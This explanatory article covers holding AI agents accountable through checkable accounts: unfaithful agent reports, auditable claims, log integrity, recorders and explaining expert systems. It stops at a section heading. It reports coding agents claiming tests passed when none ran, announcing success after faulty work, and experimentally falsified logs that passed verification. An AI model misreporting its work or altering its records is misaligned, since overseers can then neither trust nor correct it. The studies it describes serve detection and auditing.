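# Making AI systems answer for their actions through explanations that can be checked

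## What it takes for a machine to answer for what it did

Machine accountability is the study of how a computer system, or the people responsible for it, can give an account of the system's actions that someone else can check. An account states what the system did, why, and with what result. The subject draws on political science for a theory of what it means to answer to somebody, and on computer science for several ways of making programs explain their actions. Much of the recent work concerns agents, which are language models (programs that learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it) that act in steps by calling tools. An agent can read files, run commands, and edit code, and it takes in each result before the next step. Developers now give an agent a task, leave, and come back to a written report. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting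 Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that this report is often the only account a developer reads before accepting the work.

One such report contained the sentence "All tests pass." Software tests are small programs that run the code and check that it does what the programmer wanted. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the sentence with the session log, which lists the commands the agent issued. They found twelve actions. Every command among them was a text search through the test files, and none started the tests. The tests might well have passed if run, but the developer could not tell from the message that nobody had run them.

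Coding agents sometimes claim that tests passed when they haven't run any. This is common enough that *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), which puts coding agents through small staged tasks, includes such runs in one of its counts. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim of any kind in 37% of the 435 reports they sampled.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich work with three things that an agent leaves behind: a plan, a record (here the log of tool calls), and a self-report. The agent writes the plan before it starts work, for instance to read a configuration file, update some code and then run the tests. It writes the self-report as its final message to the user. The log is written by the scaffold instead, an ordinary program that passes the model's commands to the computer and records each call as it happens.

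Comparing the plan with the log shows whether the work went as intended. A mismatch is often innocent, since an agent that reads the code and finds a better route ought to drop its plan. Comparing the log with the report shows whether the report is true. Comparing the plan with the report matters when the log agrees with neither. An agent that planned to run the tests, didn't, and then reported them passing has described what it intended to do as if it had done it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw on the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who says people do something similar when they use plans as a resource while acting and afterwards reconstruct the appearance of having followed them.

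An expectation is a statement, fixed before an event, of what should happen or what a system will do. A plan is one kind of expectation. When the record differs from an expectation, the difference is called a discrepancy, and it gives an outsider something specific to ask about.

### Actor and forum

Accountability also requires someone to ask for an explanation, and the standard analysis of that role comes from the study of government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens complained that "accountability" had come to mean almost any kind of good governance, and proposed narrowing it to something an observer could look for, a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and judge its account, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a superior, a court, an audit office, a parliament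 or a journalist.

To give an account, the actor first tells the forum what it did, explaining and justifying its conduct where something went wrong. The forum then questions whether the information is adequate and the conduct legitimate, and passes judgement. Consequences range from a fine to bad publicity, and a body other than the forum may impose them. An ombudsman, for example, can expose waste but usually leaves it to parliament to put pressure on the minister. Bovens's definition requires only that consequences be possible, not that they be imposed, because without that possibility the actor is just volunteering information.

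Andreas Schedler had earlier (1999) divided accountability into answerability and enforcement. In the passages quoted in Kuppens's *Exploring the social accountability concept* (2016), answerability means that officials must report their actions and give reasons for them, while enforcement means that an overseeing body can punish those who breach their duties. Answerability has an informational part, the facts and figures, and an argumentative part, in which the forum can ask why. Schedler thought the right to ask inconvenient questions and get answers was an important start, but did not amount to accountability by itself.

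Set against this scheme, the developer who read "All tests pass" and moved on took part in the first stage only. Asking which command ran the tests would have been the second. Such questions can achieve a good deal. In a session that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent added calls meant to create missing database tables and assured the user that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and met the same errors. Under challenge, the agent went back to its own routine and found that it threw away every database instruction, because each one began with a comment. (The sample consists of cases in which a user objected and the agent conceded, so it can't tell us how often an objection works.)

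Even a complete log would not be enough to make a system accountable. Bovens treats transparency as only a precondition of accountability, since open files do not by themselves bring scrutiny from any particular forum. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, likewise distinguishes accountability from explainability. It requires an actor, a forum, standards, a process and implications, all present together. The standards are easy to forget, but "all tests pass" is a good answer only if someone has settled which tests count.

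It is hard to put a machine in the actor's place because nobody can fine a language model. *Follow the Norm* (2026) observes that AI systems are not persons with moral standing, although their human-like manner encourages users to treat them as accountable persons, and it proposes the notion of a "proxy actor" for them. Kun's solution in *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) is more direct. The forum puts its questions about the AI to a responsible party, such as the company that developed or operates it, and that party bears the sanctions, which should lead to changes in later versions of the system. Kun holds that accountability requires sanctions, and judged that neither market pressure nor legal duty was yet strong enough to secure accountability reliably.

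This division seems right. People and organisations keep the duty to answer, and the machine provides an account that they can bring to the forum and that the forum can challenge.

### What was done, what resulted, and why

Picking it apart requires some sorting, because an account mixes statements that call for different tests.

Some of a system's statements are about what it did, such as editing a file or posting a comment. Checking them means looking for a matching entry in the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich give the example of an agent that claimed to have posted a review comment, and the log held exactly one command doing so. Their other example is an agent that claimed to have pushed its changes to a shared server, but the log held no push. A denial such as "I did not modify the configuration" passes the check if no entry touches that file. These checks require a complete log that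 the agent could not alter.

Claims about results are harder to check, because a list of commands does not directly confirm a state of the world. Checking them takes an observation of the right object, made after the action. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that sent off a fix and reported the live service "deployed and healthy". A health check had come back positive, but for an older version of the software, and the new version had not yet started. For this reason, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest linking each claimed outcome to the action that verified it, and marking for the reader any outcome that has no such action. "All tests pass" would be marked this way. The claim is unsupported, which is weaker than contradicted; a failing test run in the log would have contradicted it. A sceptic can often check a result again, as the developer can here by running the tests.

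An agent can also do good work and report it badly. In another session that Yang and colleagues studied, the agent merged the changes correctly and passed 225 tests, but sent the result to the wrong repository and announced "Done". Checking the work therefore doesn't show that the report is accurate, so each needs its own check.

That leaves "why", which covers two different questions. One is about the world, such as why there was no sound. An agent in the same collection stated as fact that a particular audio component had caused the silence. Testing that diagnosis requires changing only that component and seeing whether the sound returns. The session included no such test. A later workaround restored the sound, but it bypassed a whole chain of parts, so it could not show whether the component the agent blamed was the cause.

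The other question is why the system did what it did. In the opening case, the model may have treated a search through the test files as equivalent to running them, something in its training may favour confident endings, or it may have planned to run the tests later and the session moved on. The log would be identical in each case because it records the commands and not what produced them, so an explanation can't be checked against a log entry or a finished state. One can instead change the supposed cause and see whether the behaviour changes. This takes many repetitions, since a language model may act differently on two runs of the same task, and it makes the system's own reasons the hardest part of an account to check.

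### Faithful and plausible explanations

Explanations are also the part that readers are least able to judge by instinct. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that people tend to confuse. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it reflects the process that produced the output. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst combination, because a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend may mistake a sensible-sounding explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

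Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not have needed the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can help people do their work without being faithful, and imagine a system that "explains" its correct answers by highlighting random content words and its wrong answers by highlighting random punctuation. Users would soon do better with this system because they would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, but the highlighting would show nothing about how the system decided. Jacovi and Goldberg add that every explanation simplifies and so loses something. It therefore makes more sense to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and inputs, than to reject it over a single counterexample.

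How hard this is depends on the kind of system. A symbolic system works with explicit facts and rules, such as "a vehicle that is braking slows down", and can list the rules it applied to reach a conclusion. That list can serve as an explanation that people can check, though they may dispute the rules or find that a step is missing. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until somebody verifies it. A neural network, the kind of system underneath a language model, has no such list of rules. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that language models develop their own strategies during training, and that these strategies are spread over billions of computations for each word and are inscrutable even to the developers. Neuro-symbolic systems place explicit rules or facts around or alongside a neural network.

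One way to get an explanation of a model's answer is to ask the model for it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) questions whether such an explanation is introspection, because the model generates it by the same process as the original answer, without access to information about that process. Asking for an explanation may also change the answer it was supposed to explain.

### Why a self-written report is not an instrument reading

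A fuel gauge's designer can study how it goes wrong, because someone chose what it measures and how it displays the result, and a mechanic can check it against a dipstick. Research on trust in automation developed around displays and logs of this sort. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out that an agent's report is different because the process that did the work also writes the description of it. Mistakes in the work can therefore carry over into the report. If the model mistook a text search for a test run while working, it will probably repeat the mistake in its summary, which will read smoothly because nothing in it conflicts with the mistake.

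Agents' reports also seem to err toward claiming success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a study of coding agents that build other agents, compared the agents' final reports with what they had done, what they had delivered and the feedback they had seen. Nine reports conflicted with that record, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with it. These numbers are small, and a report that claims less gives a checker less to contradict. Still, if the pattern holds, an agent's admission of failure is more credible than its claim of success.

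Reading the log is often a better way to find out what a machine did than relying on the machine's own account. An account that merely repeats the log saves time at best, so a useful one must add something the log lacks, and it must be possible to refute what it adds. *Reasonableness Monitors* (Gilpin, 2018) offers one idea, from symbolic AI, of how that might work. Each part of a machine should be able to explain the behaviour of the parts it works with, in light of their common goal. When no explanation can account for what a neighbouring part did, this is evidence that the part has failed, that someone has subverted it, or that communication has broken down.

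*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes another test, for language models, based on the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. The observer sees a model's answer, with and without its explanation, and predicts how the model would answer a slightly different question. This avoids the problem in the punctuation example because the observer gets credit only for predicting the model's behaviour, not for spotting its mistakes. The same comparison would also suit accounts in general. One reviewer would get the record, and another would get both the record and the machine's account of it, to test whether the second reviewer is better at finding what went wrong or predicting what the system will do next.

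## Deciding which claims can be checked and who keeps the records

Every check described so far needs a claim specific enough to be shown false and a reliable record. "All tests pass" is fairly specific, since a reader can look for one kind of command in one session log. Companies make much broader claims about their agents, such as that a person approves every external email or that the system logs every action. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) sets out what such a claim needs before anyone can check it.

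### From a loose statement to a checkable claim

"A person approves every external email" leaves a lot open. A click in a chat window might count as approval, or perhaps only a formal permission does. The sentence gives no dates, and an auditor who wanted to test it would not know where to look. Zhao calls a claim auditable when its maker has specified four things:

- the policy, and which version of it applies
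- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, all of them obtainable and each with a named writer
- a decision rule, which fixes what findings lead to what verdict

"Our agent is safe" fails this test whatever the logs contain. The maker also has to settle all four before reading any records. Otherwise, a company could usually choose a meaning of "external" or "approval" under which the month's records showed no violations.

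Zhao adapts the idea from auditing. Under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work, a practitioner must consider two things before taking on a job: whether the criteria are suitable and whether the necessary evidence can be obtained. Zhao borrows only this structure and leaves out professional matters such as sampling and the auditor's independence.

The paper's example is a firm whose agent may read one case folder, summarise it and email documents. The firm's rewritten claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address between 1 and 31 March 2026 met policy P-7, version 3. P-7 requires each such email to be covered by a grant, which is a permission issued by a program called the authorization server. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, which changes if the file changes.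 A signed-in person must have approved the grant before the email was sent. One grant may list several documents for one recipient, so a person can approve them together. Grants that the agent obtains on its own behalf don't count.

Three records are relevant to the claim, and a different system writes each one. The agent writes its own log, the authorization server logs the grants, and the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, logs the deliveries.

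This version is narrower than the firm's original sentence because it doesn't cover emails without attachments. The firm could pass an audit of the narrow claim and keep advertising the broad one. Zhao recommends keeping the completed worksheet with the public claim, which would at least let readers see the difference.

### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

An auditor can then reach one of three verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the records show that at least one action within its scope broke the policy. It is supported if the auditor has evidence that the records captured every such action and that each one followed the policy. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

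The claim is easier to contradict than to support because it covers every email. A single unapproved email refutes it, but supporting it requires ruling out unapproved emails that nobody recorded. Contradiction is harder when the violation is the absence of something, such as a grant. Failing to find a grant in a log full of gaps is weak evidence that nobody issued one, so even a contradiction then depends on the grant log being complete for the relevant period.

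The operator will want to treat an undecidable claim as a pass, while a critic will want to call it a failure. Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record has a gap. It's hard to see how a general rule could settle that, since the operator may have lost the record through carelessness or bad luck, or destroyed it deliberately.

### One month of email in five states

Zhao follows the March claim through five states of the evidence. The records are constructed for teaching, and no agent ran.

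In State A the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which lists an email tool with no limit on recipients and an approval step. From this the auditor can tell that the agent could email anyone, although its task involved only one outside lawyer. The auditor cannot tell whether the claim about March is true, because a configuration contains no record of emails sent.

State B concerns one email, labelled tx-19. The agent's log lists a grant, and the authorization server's log shows that a user called Alvarez approved that grant at 10:02:11 for the same recipient and attachment hash. Four seconds later, the gateway logged a delivery to that recipient and recorded a matching hash, which it had computed itself. Three records, each written by a different system, therefore support the finding that this email met the policy. Confirming the claim about the whole month still requires the same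 match for every other delivery.

In State C the auditor checks tx-23, an email the agent sent to a press address on 6 March. The gateway logged the delivery. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat interface, under Alvarez's account, but no reference to a grant. The authorization server's log is complete for the period in which anyone could have issued a grant, and it contains none that covers this email, which contradicts the March claim. Alvarez may well have clicked "yes" and meant it, but P-7 requires a grant, and the only evidence of the click comes from the agent's own interface.

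In State D, the agent's log lists no grant for tx-31 and lacks the identifier that would link the email to the other logs. The server's grant records for that hour would have decided the verdict, but they were lost in a storage migration, so the verdict for this email is undecidable. The auditor should not report a violation, because the grant may have existed, but should report the loss as a record-keeping failure. Lost hours can also undo findings about other emails. If the lost hour had come before the agent sent tx-23, it might have contained the grant missing for that email, and the contradiction would no longer stand.

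In State E, the agent's log has a valid signature and passes every integrity check, but it lists three emails. The gateway's log shows four external emails with attachments from the agent's account. No grant matches the fourth, so it would be another violation if the agent sent it. The agent may have sent it by a route outside its logging, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The email stays undecidable until another record, such as the gateway's note of which program connected to it, shows who sent it.

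The email tx-23 by itself contradicts the March claim as a whole. Without that email, the claim would still have lacked support until somebody matched every delivery in March to a grant.

### What agents add to ordinary auditing

Zhao draws three conditions from the case. Something other than the agent's own log must cover the agent's actions, the evidence of approval must be tied to the exact action, and the auditor must test separately whether a log is complete and whether anyone has altered it. Under stated assumptions, Zhao proves that no reliable rule can return "supported" when any of these conditions is unmet.

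An auditor needs a record independent of the agent because the agent can leave actions out of its own log. Suppose the agent sent two emails in March, both with valid grants, and logged both. Now suppose it also sent a third email without a grant and didn't log it. An auditor who has only the agent's log sees the same file in both cases. If the claim is that every email had a valid grant, "supported" would be wrong in the second case and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a rule that never errs has to answer "undecidable". The gateway's log lets the auditor tell the cases apart because the third email appears in it only if the agent sent it.

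Much the same reasoning applies to approval. If only the agent's software records the approval, or if the independent record omits the recipient or the attachment, the records could be the same even if nobody had approved sending that file to that person. An approval to "send the summary" might then seem to cover sending the wrong document to the wrong address. Zhao points to this gap in AIMS, a current internet draft on agent identity, whose minimum audit fields include the action requested but not details such as the recipient. The draft does state that clicks in an agent's own interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

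Zhao argues that having a person approve every action one at a time may encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion without examining it. Granting permission for a well-defined batch of actions takes less effort and can still be checked.

The proofs assume that the agent's side may leave actions out of its records but never invents any, and that independent writers accurately record what passes through them. Dropping the assumption about invention would not make a self-written log easier to check, since even more different months could produce the same file. It would also weaken contradictions, because the case against tx-23 relies partly on the agent's own entry to show that the agent sent the email, rather than someone sharing its account. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, since a gateway helps little if the agent can send mail without going through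 it.

Nobody has yet shown that auditors reach better verdicts this way. Zhao describes the experiment that is still needed. Researchers would plant known violations in a full set of records, delete fields or whole logs, and count the correct and incorrect verdicts.

### How a verified log can leave something out

In a hash chain, each log entry stores a hash of the entry before it. If someone edits an entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. A signature ties the entries to whoever holds the signing key. Together, the hash chain and signature protect integrity, meaning that nobody has altered the entries since the writer made them.

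A hash chain can't show that a log is complete. If the agent sends an email and its software never logs it, the next entry links to the previous one and the chain is unbroken. Someone who controls the whole log can also delete an entry, recompute all the later hashes and sign the result again. Regularly giving another party a copy of the latest hash exposes that kind of rewriting, but it doesn't reveal events that were never logged.

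Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay*. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding tool, and made its scaffold falsify the log while running. In 14 runs the scaffold left out the model's reply, and in 14 more it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

Logs can also be incomplete when nobody is trying to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used scaffold, accepts one tool call per turn. If a model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but the saved log contains neither the reply nor the rejection. The same happens when a call contains an argument that SWE-agent rejects. In one set of 28 runs of the released software, 19 logs lacked tool calls that the model had made. Of the 365 unaltered logs that Dai and colleagues compared with an outside record, 33 would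 have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. A reader could not have identified those 33 by looking at the logs.

Dai and colleagues also tested readers. Three language models correctly named the fault the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs when given a log, and in 17% or less when given only the finished code. The readers did much worse at noticing when someone had altered a log. The results below are for 115 pairs of original and altered logs, with the human figures decided by a majority of three people per log.

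| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Clean logs called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human volunteers | 37% | 10% |

Dai and colleagues revised their method until a strong model, shown the original and altered logs side by side, could not pick out the altered one more often than chance. Cruder tampering would presumably be easier to catch, but reading a log more attentively does not seem to replace having something to compare it with.

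### Choosing a recorder

Other industries had to decide who should keep the record long before language models existed, and cars are a simple case. An event data recorder saves measurements such as speed, braking and throttle position from the moments before a crash. Under the American rule of 2006, recorders had to save five seconds of data at two readings a second. Later research by NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, found that this was often too short to capture what drivers did before crashes at intersections or when leaving the road. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) phases in a requirement for twenty seconds at ten readings a second, which gives 200 readings per measurement instead of ten. The phase-in starts in September 2028 and reaches all recorder-equipped cars from the larger manufacturers in September 2031.

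The recorder keeps this data only when something triggers it, such as a crash or an airbag going off. Dangerous driving that doesn't trigger the recorder leaves no such record. Speed and braking data also don't establish who was driving. An IEEE group that commented on the rule argued for an additional recorder, designed for automated vehicles, that distinguishes human from machine operation.

Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that robots carry an equivalent of the aircraft flight recorder. It would continuously store sensor data and the robot's internal status, so that investigators could find out how and why a robot had caused an accident. Some experimental robots contain an "ethical governor", a component that reasons explicitly about the ethics of an action. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) suggested that if the recorder also logged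 the governor's successive internal states, an investigator could discover exactly why the robot decided wrongly. That could work for a governor built from readable rules, but a log of a neural network's internal states would give the investigator billions of numbers without showing the reason for the decision.

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a draft standard. Data flows only from the robot to the box, so the box can't interfere with the robot. Once the storage is full, new records overwrite the oldest. Each record carries a non-cryptographic checksum, a number computed from the record's contents. It catches accidental damage but not deliberate edits, because anyone who edits a record can compute a new checksum to match. The field for the robot's decision and the reason for it is optional, as are all the sensor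 readings. The box also has to store whatever the robot's controller sends it, so its records are less independent than a mail gateway's.

A staged accident illustrates what such a box contributes. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) had volunteers act out a day in a warehouse. One volunteer played Paul, a worker who wore a powered frame on his arms to help him lift boxes. Paul quarrelled with a colleague, who fell and accused Paul of using the frame to push him. Later, a box fell on Paul while he was working alone. Two investigators who had not seen any of this then interviewed the participants and examined the data.

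The investigators never established whether Paul had pushed his colleague. The black box had recorded no movement of the frame's arms at the time, which suggested he had not. But a fault that day had kept the box from recording the muscle sensor readings, so the investigators had little confidence in that conclusion. Complete readings might have shown whether Paul pushed his colleague, but they could not have shown whether he meant any harm.

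The second accident was easier to investigate. Every reading dropped to zero as the box fell, and the investigators correctly concluded that the frame had lost power. The organisers had planned the power cut. But a row of zeros could also mean that the recorder had failed, so the debriefing produced a proposal for a "heartbeat", a regular entry that records only that the robot is powered up and working. A heartbeat lets an investigator distinguish a quiet period from a broken recorder, which matters just as much for the logs of software agents. The investigators also warned that data logs can be persuasive and misleading because they give only part of the story. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes how investigators in aviation and healthcare handle this by considering recorder data alongside interviews and the organisation's own documents.

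Software agents mostly come with the least independent arrangement of all, a log that the scaffold keeps about its own session. It can hold a great deal, including the model's messages, the details of its tool calls and the results. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. Thirteen keep nothing of the kind. The other three keep a log to which the software can only add entries, but the same software writes it. (A language model did the examining, and a model from another company agreed with fifteen of its sixteen verdicts and also found no framework that passed.)

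Dai and colleagues address this with a second record, which they call a ledger, written by a process that the scaffold does not control. The ledger records everything that passes between scaffold and model, every process that starts on the computer, and every file that changes. A program compares it with the scaffold's log, treating items missing from the log as omissions and items found only in the log as inventions or rewrites. On one set of runs, with all the rules fixed beforehand, the program reported 64 of 66 alterations. It reported no invented text in the 84 untouched logs, but it did report omissions in 15 of them, and in all 15 SWE-agent had in fact dropped calls.

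Dai and colleagues had already refined those rules on an earlier set of logs, where the exemptions they named in advance left 37 of 115 clean logs wrongly flagged. Most of these false alarms came from the last tool output of a session, which never appears in the traffic because the scaffold doesn't send it back to the model. Further exemptions reduced the number of wrongly flagged logs to one. Using the method on a new kind of log will probably require similar adjustments.

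Logging the model's traffic also fails when a scaffold deceives the model as well as the auditor. Dai and colleagues built a scaffold that changed a failing test result into a passing one before the model saw it, so the traffic log recorded the false result. The process log exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failing result to change, because it recorded the exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes to signal success or failure. But an exit code doesn't include the rest of the tool's output, so a scaffold can rewrite that content without either log showing the change. A list of processes would have been enough for the developer who read "All tests pass" when no tests had run, since it would have contained no test run.

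Whoever operates the ledger could rewrite it. Dai and colleagues checked for this in one set of runs by comparing the ledger with the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls, and every copy matched exactly. Where no outside party keeps copies, the auditor has to trust the operator.

A gateway such as the firm's mail server is cheaper and doesn't need access to the agent's internals, but it records only one kind of effect. If the agent had uploaded the document to a website, the mail log would have no record of it. The fourth email in the March case also shows that even when an effect is recorded, it may be unclear who caused it.

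Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards ProofWeave*, try to record more at the moment an agent acts. A harmless final answer may mean that the agent never attempted anything risky, that a safety control blocked the attempt, or that the attempt succeeded and left little trace. To distinguish these cases, ProofWeave creates one signed record of the agent's declared intent, its attempted action, the control's decision and the policy in force at the time. Its checks return pass, fail or indeterminate, much like Zhao's verdicts. Lupo and colleagues acknowledge that the ledger does not prove that every statement in it is true or that it contains every event.

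The intent field holds what the agent declared, which may not be what produced the action. Other recorders do not capture intent either. A gateway logs that an email left and an authorization server logs that someone approved it, but neither records what that person understood. Zhao lists the approver's understanding and legal responsibility as things that cannot be established even when every record is present. Rules about meaning are also hard to check. "Discloses no identifying information" is a sensible policy for an email agent, but an auditor cannot determine from timestamps, recipients and hashes whether the agent followed it.

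### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, to monitoring it after it reaches the market, and to monitoring it in operation.

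Article 12 prescribes minimum log contents for only one category of high-risk system, remote biometric identification, which includes systems that search a database for a face. These logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The article also doesn't require anyone other than the system's own software to write the log, so a provider could apparently comply with the kind of self-written record that passed verification in all 28 of Dai and colleagues' falsified runs. Zhao objects that the article does not identify the records that would settle any particular claim.

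The duty has not yet taken effect. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which includes the changes made by the Digital Omnibus amending law, gives two start dates for the high-risk rules: 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into the regulated products covered by Annex I. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use or the product it belongs to, so Article 12 may never apply to a firm with an ordinary email agent.

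## Recording the reasons for each conclusion as it is drawn

A symbolic program can store the reasons for each conclusion by noting which rule and facts led to it. A mail gateway or a crash recorder stores what happened but not why, so an investigator has to work out the reasons afterwards. Programs that advised doctors and analysed electrical circuits already recorded reasons in this way in the 1970s.

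### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

MYCIN was a Stanford program that advised doctors on infections. Its knowledge consisted mainly of if-then rules from medical experts. Each rule had a number for how strongly its conditions supported its conclusion, with 1 meaning certainty. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, print part of a consultation that depends on two of these rules. Slightly simplified, they are:

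- **Rule 037:** if the organism is gram-negative (a result of a laboratory stain), rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen, and the patient did not catch it in hospital, then it probably belongs to the category Enterobacteriaceae (0.8).
- **Rule 003:** if the blood sample came from a sterile source, and a known member of the organism's category matches the organism in how it responds to air, then that member is probably the organism's identity (0.9).

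MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify the organism, it tried Rule 003, which required the organism's category. Finding the category became a new goal, so MYCIN tried Rule 037, which required knowing whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. MYCIN had no rule for working that out, so it asked the doctor. As it worked, it built a "history tree" that stored each goal, the rules it had tried, and whether each had succeeded and, if not, why.

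The doctor could type WHY instead of answering. MYCIN then went one step up the tree and printed Rule 037, separating the conditions already established from the one about the hospital, which was still open. A second WHY went up another step, to Rule 003, which needed the category to identify the organism. HOW went down the tree. When the doctor asked how MYCIN had established that the organism could live with or without oxygen, it cited Rule 027. When asked the same about the organism being gram-negative, it printed "You said so" and the number of the question. A doctor who disagreed with the advice could therefore find the rule or answer to dispute.

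The tree also helped MYCIN answer questions about conclusions it had not reached. If a doctor asked why it had not concluded that a particular organism was present, MYCIN could look up the rules that would have led to that conclusion and report what had stopped it from using them. An ordinary log of actions isn't enough to answer such a question, because it has no entries for conclusions a program considered and rejected.

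### Why the rule is sound

Clancey found the limits of these explanations while building GUIDON, a program to teach MYCIN's rules to medical students. One rule tells MYCIN not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) explains that MYCIN could cite this rule but not justify it, because nobody had programmed in the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN could answer WHY only by giving the rule that required a given fact and the goal that rule served.

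The missing reason matters most in unusual cases. A doctor who knows that the rule protects a child's teeth might break it to save the child's life, but a program that has only the rule can't make that judgement.

MYCIN also could not explain the order of its questions. It established that an infection was meningitis before checking whether bacteria had caused it, because the rule's author had listed the conditions in that order. The author had a strategy in mind but had not recorded it. Where several rules served the same goal, MYCIN tried them in numerical order, so it might ask about alcoholism before steroids for no medical reason.

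Adding the missing reasons is hard. Clancey found that doctors often could not explain rules they believed and followed. A causal explanation also has no natural end, and the one for tetracycline soon reaches the theory of chemical bonds. Even a good teaching explanation may be false. Medical students learned to associate low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by thinking of bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have since discredited that explanation, but it still helps students remember the rule. It is an example of the useful but unfaithful explanations that Jacovi and Goldberg describe.

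Swartout (1983) argued in *XPLAIN* that programmers leave out these reasons when they write a program. The programmer needs to know why a method is sound, but the finished program runs without that knowledge, just as someone can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder does. Swartout worked on a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose helpful dose is close to its poisonous one. An older version translated its code into English. It could report that it had set a reduction factor to 0.75 because the patient's calcium was high, but not why high calcium called for less of the drug. It also reported bookkeeping steps, such as adding a condition to a list, which was accurate but probably confusing.

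Swartout's solution was XPLAIN, a system that wrote the advisor and kept a record of how it did so. It started with medical facts and general methods. One fact was that low potassium and digitalis both make other parts of the heart more likely to take over setting its pace, which can cause a dangerous rhythm. One method was to give less of a drug when something about the patient makes the drug's harmful effects worse. XPLAIN searched for facts that fitted this method, found low potassium and high calcium, and wrote a check for each. It also stored the steps that led from the general goal of administering digitalis to each check. When a doctor asked why the advisor needed the patient's potassium level, XPLAIN could use that record to explain the risk to the heart.

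If a programmer had instead written the explanations by hand and attached them to the code, someone might later have changed the code and forgotten to change the text. XPLAIN avoided this problem because it produced both the program and the explanation from the same structure. It could not check whether the medical facts it started from were true. It also could not clear up misunderstandings about its own questions, such as one that arose in informal trials of the older program, when one person wondered whether "stable" kidney function included function that was stable but abnormal.

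### Beliefs that store their supports

A program that makes assumptions has to withdraw them when they turn out to be wrong. Stallman and Sussman, in *Forward Reasoning and Dependency-Directed Backtracking in a System for Computer-Aided Circuit Analysis* (1977), built a circuit-analysis program that stored each fact it deduced together with the rule and earlier facts it had used. If its assumptions led to a contradiction, the program used these records to find the assumptions responsible and withdrew one of them. A simpler program would undo its latest assumption, even if that assumption had nothing to do with the contradiction.

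*A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance* (Doyle, 1979) describes a truth maintenance system, which stores the reasons for a program's beliefs and revises the beliefs when a reason no longer holds. Doyle notes that these records could also help explain the actions of "responsible" programs.

Suppose a program of this kind has to decide whether developers may merge a code change into a product. It might hold these beliefs:

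| Belief | What supports it |
|---|---|
| A. The test run finished without an error | Process log |
| B. The test run used the current version | Assumption |
| C. The build server compiled the current version | Server log |
| D. A reviewer approved the change | Review record |
| E. The current version passes its tests | A and B together |
| F. The current version compiles | E alone, or C alone |
| G. The developers may merge the change | D and E together |

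Now someone discovers that the tests ran on an older version, so the program withdraws B. Belief E needed both A and B, so the program withdraws it too, along with G. It keeps F, because C supports F independently. The program can determine these changes from the stored links without repeating the rest of its reasoning.

The program uses the same links to answer the question "What if the reviewer had not approved?" It temporarily withdraws D, looks for beliefs that have lost their support, and then restores D. Only G depends on D. Withdrawing C in the same way changes no other belief, because E still supports F.

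Withdrawing D is different from assuming that the reviewer rejected the change. If another rule sends rejected changes back to their author, only a rejection would trigger that rule, so withdrawing D would not. The answer also covers only what the program would conclude. In the office, somebody might have asked a second reviewer.

If a developer runs the current version and a test fails, that contradicts E, and the links lead back to A and B. The developer can check those two without involving the reviewer. The agent that reported a service "deployed and healthy" after checking an older version had in effect assumed something like B. If it had stored a list of what its conclusion rested on, the user could have checked that assumption.

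### Checking how people used information

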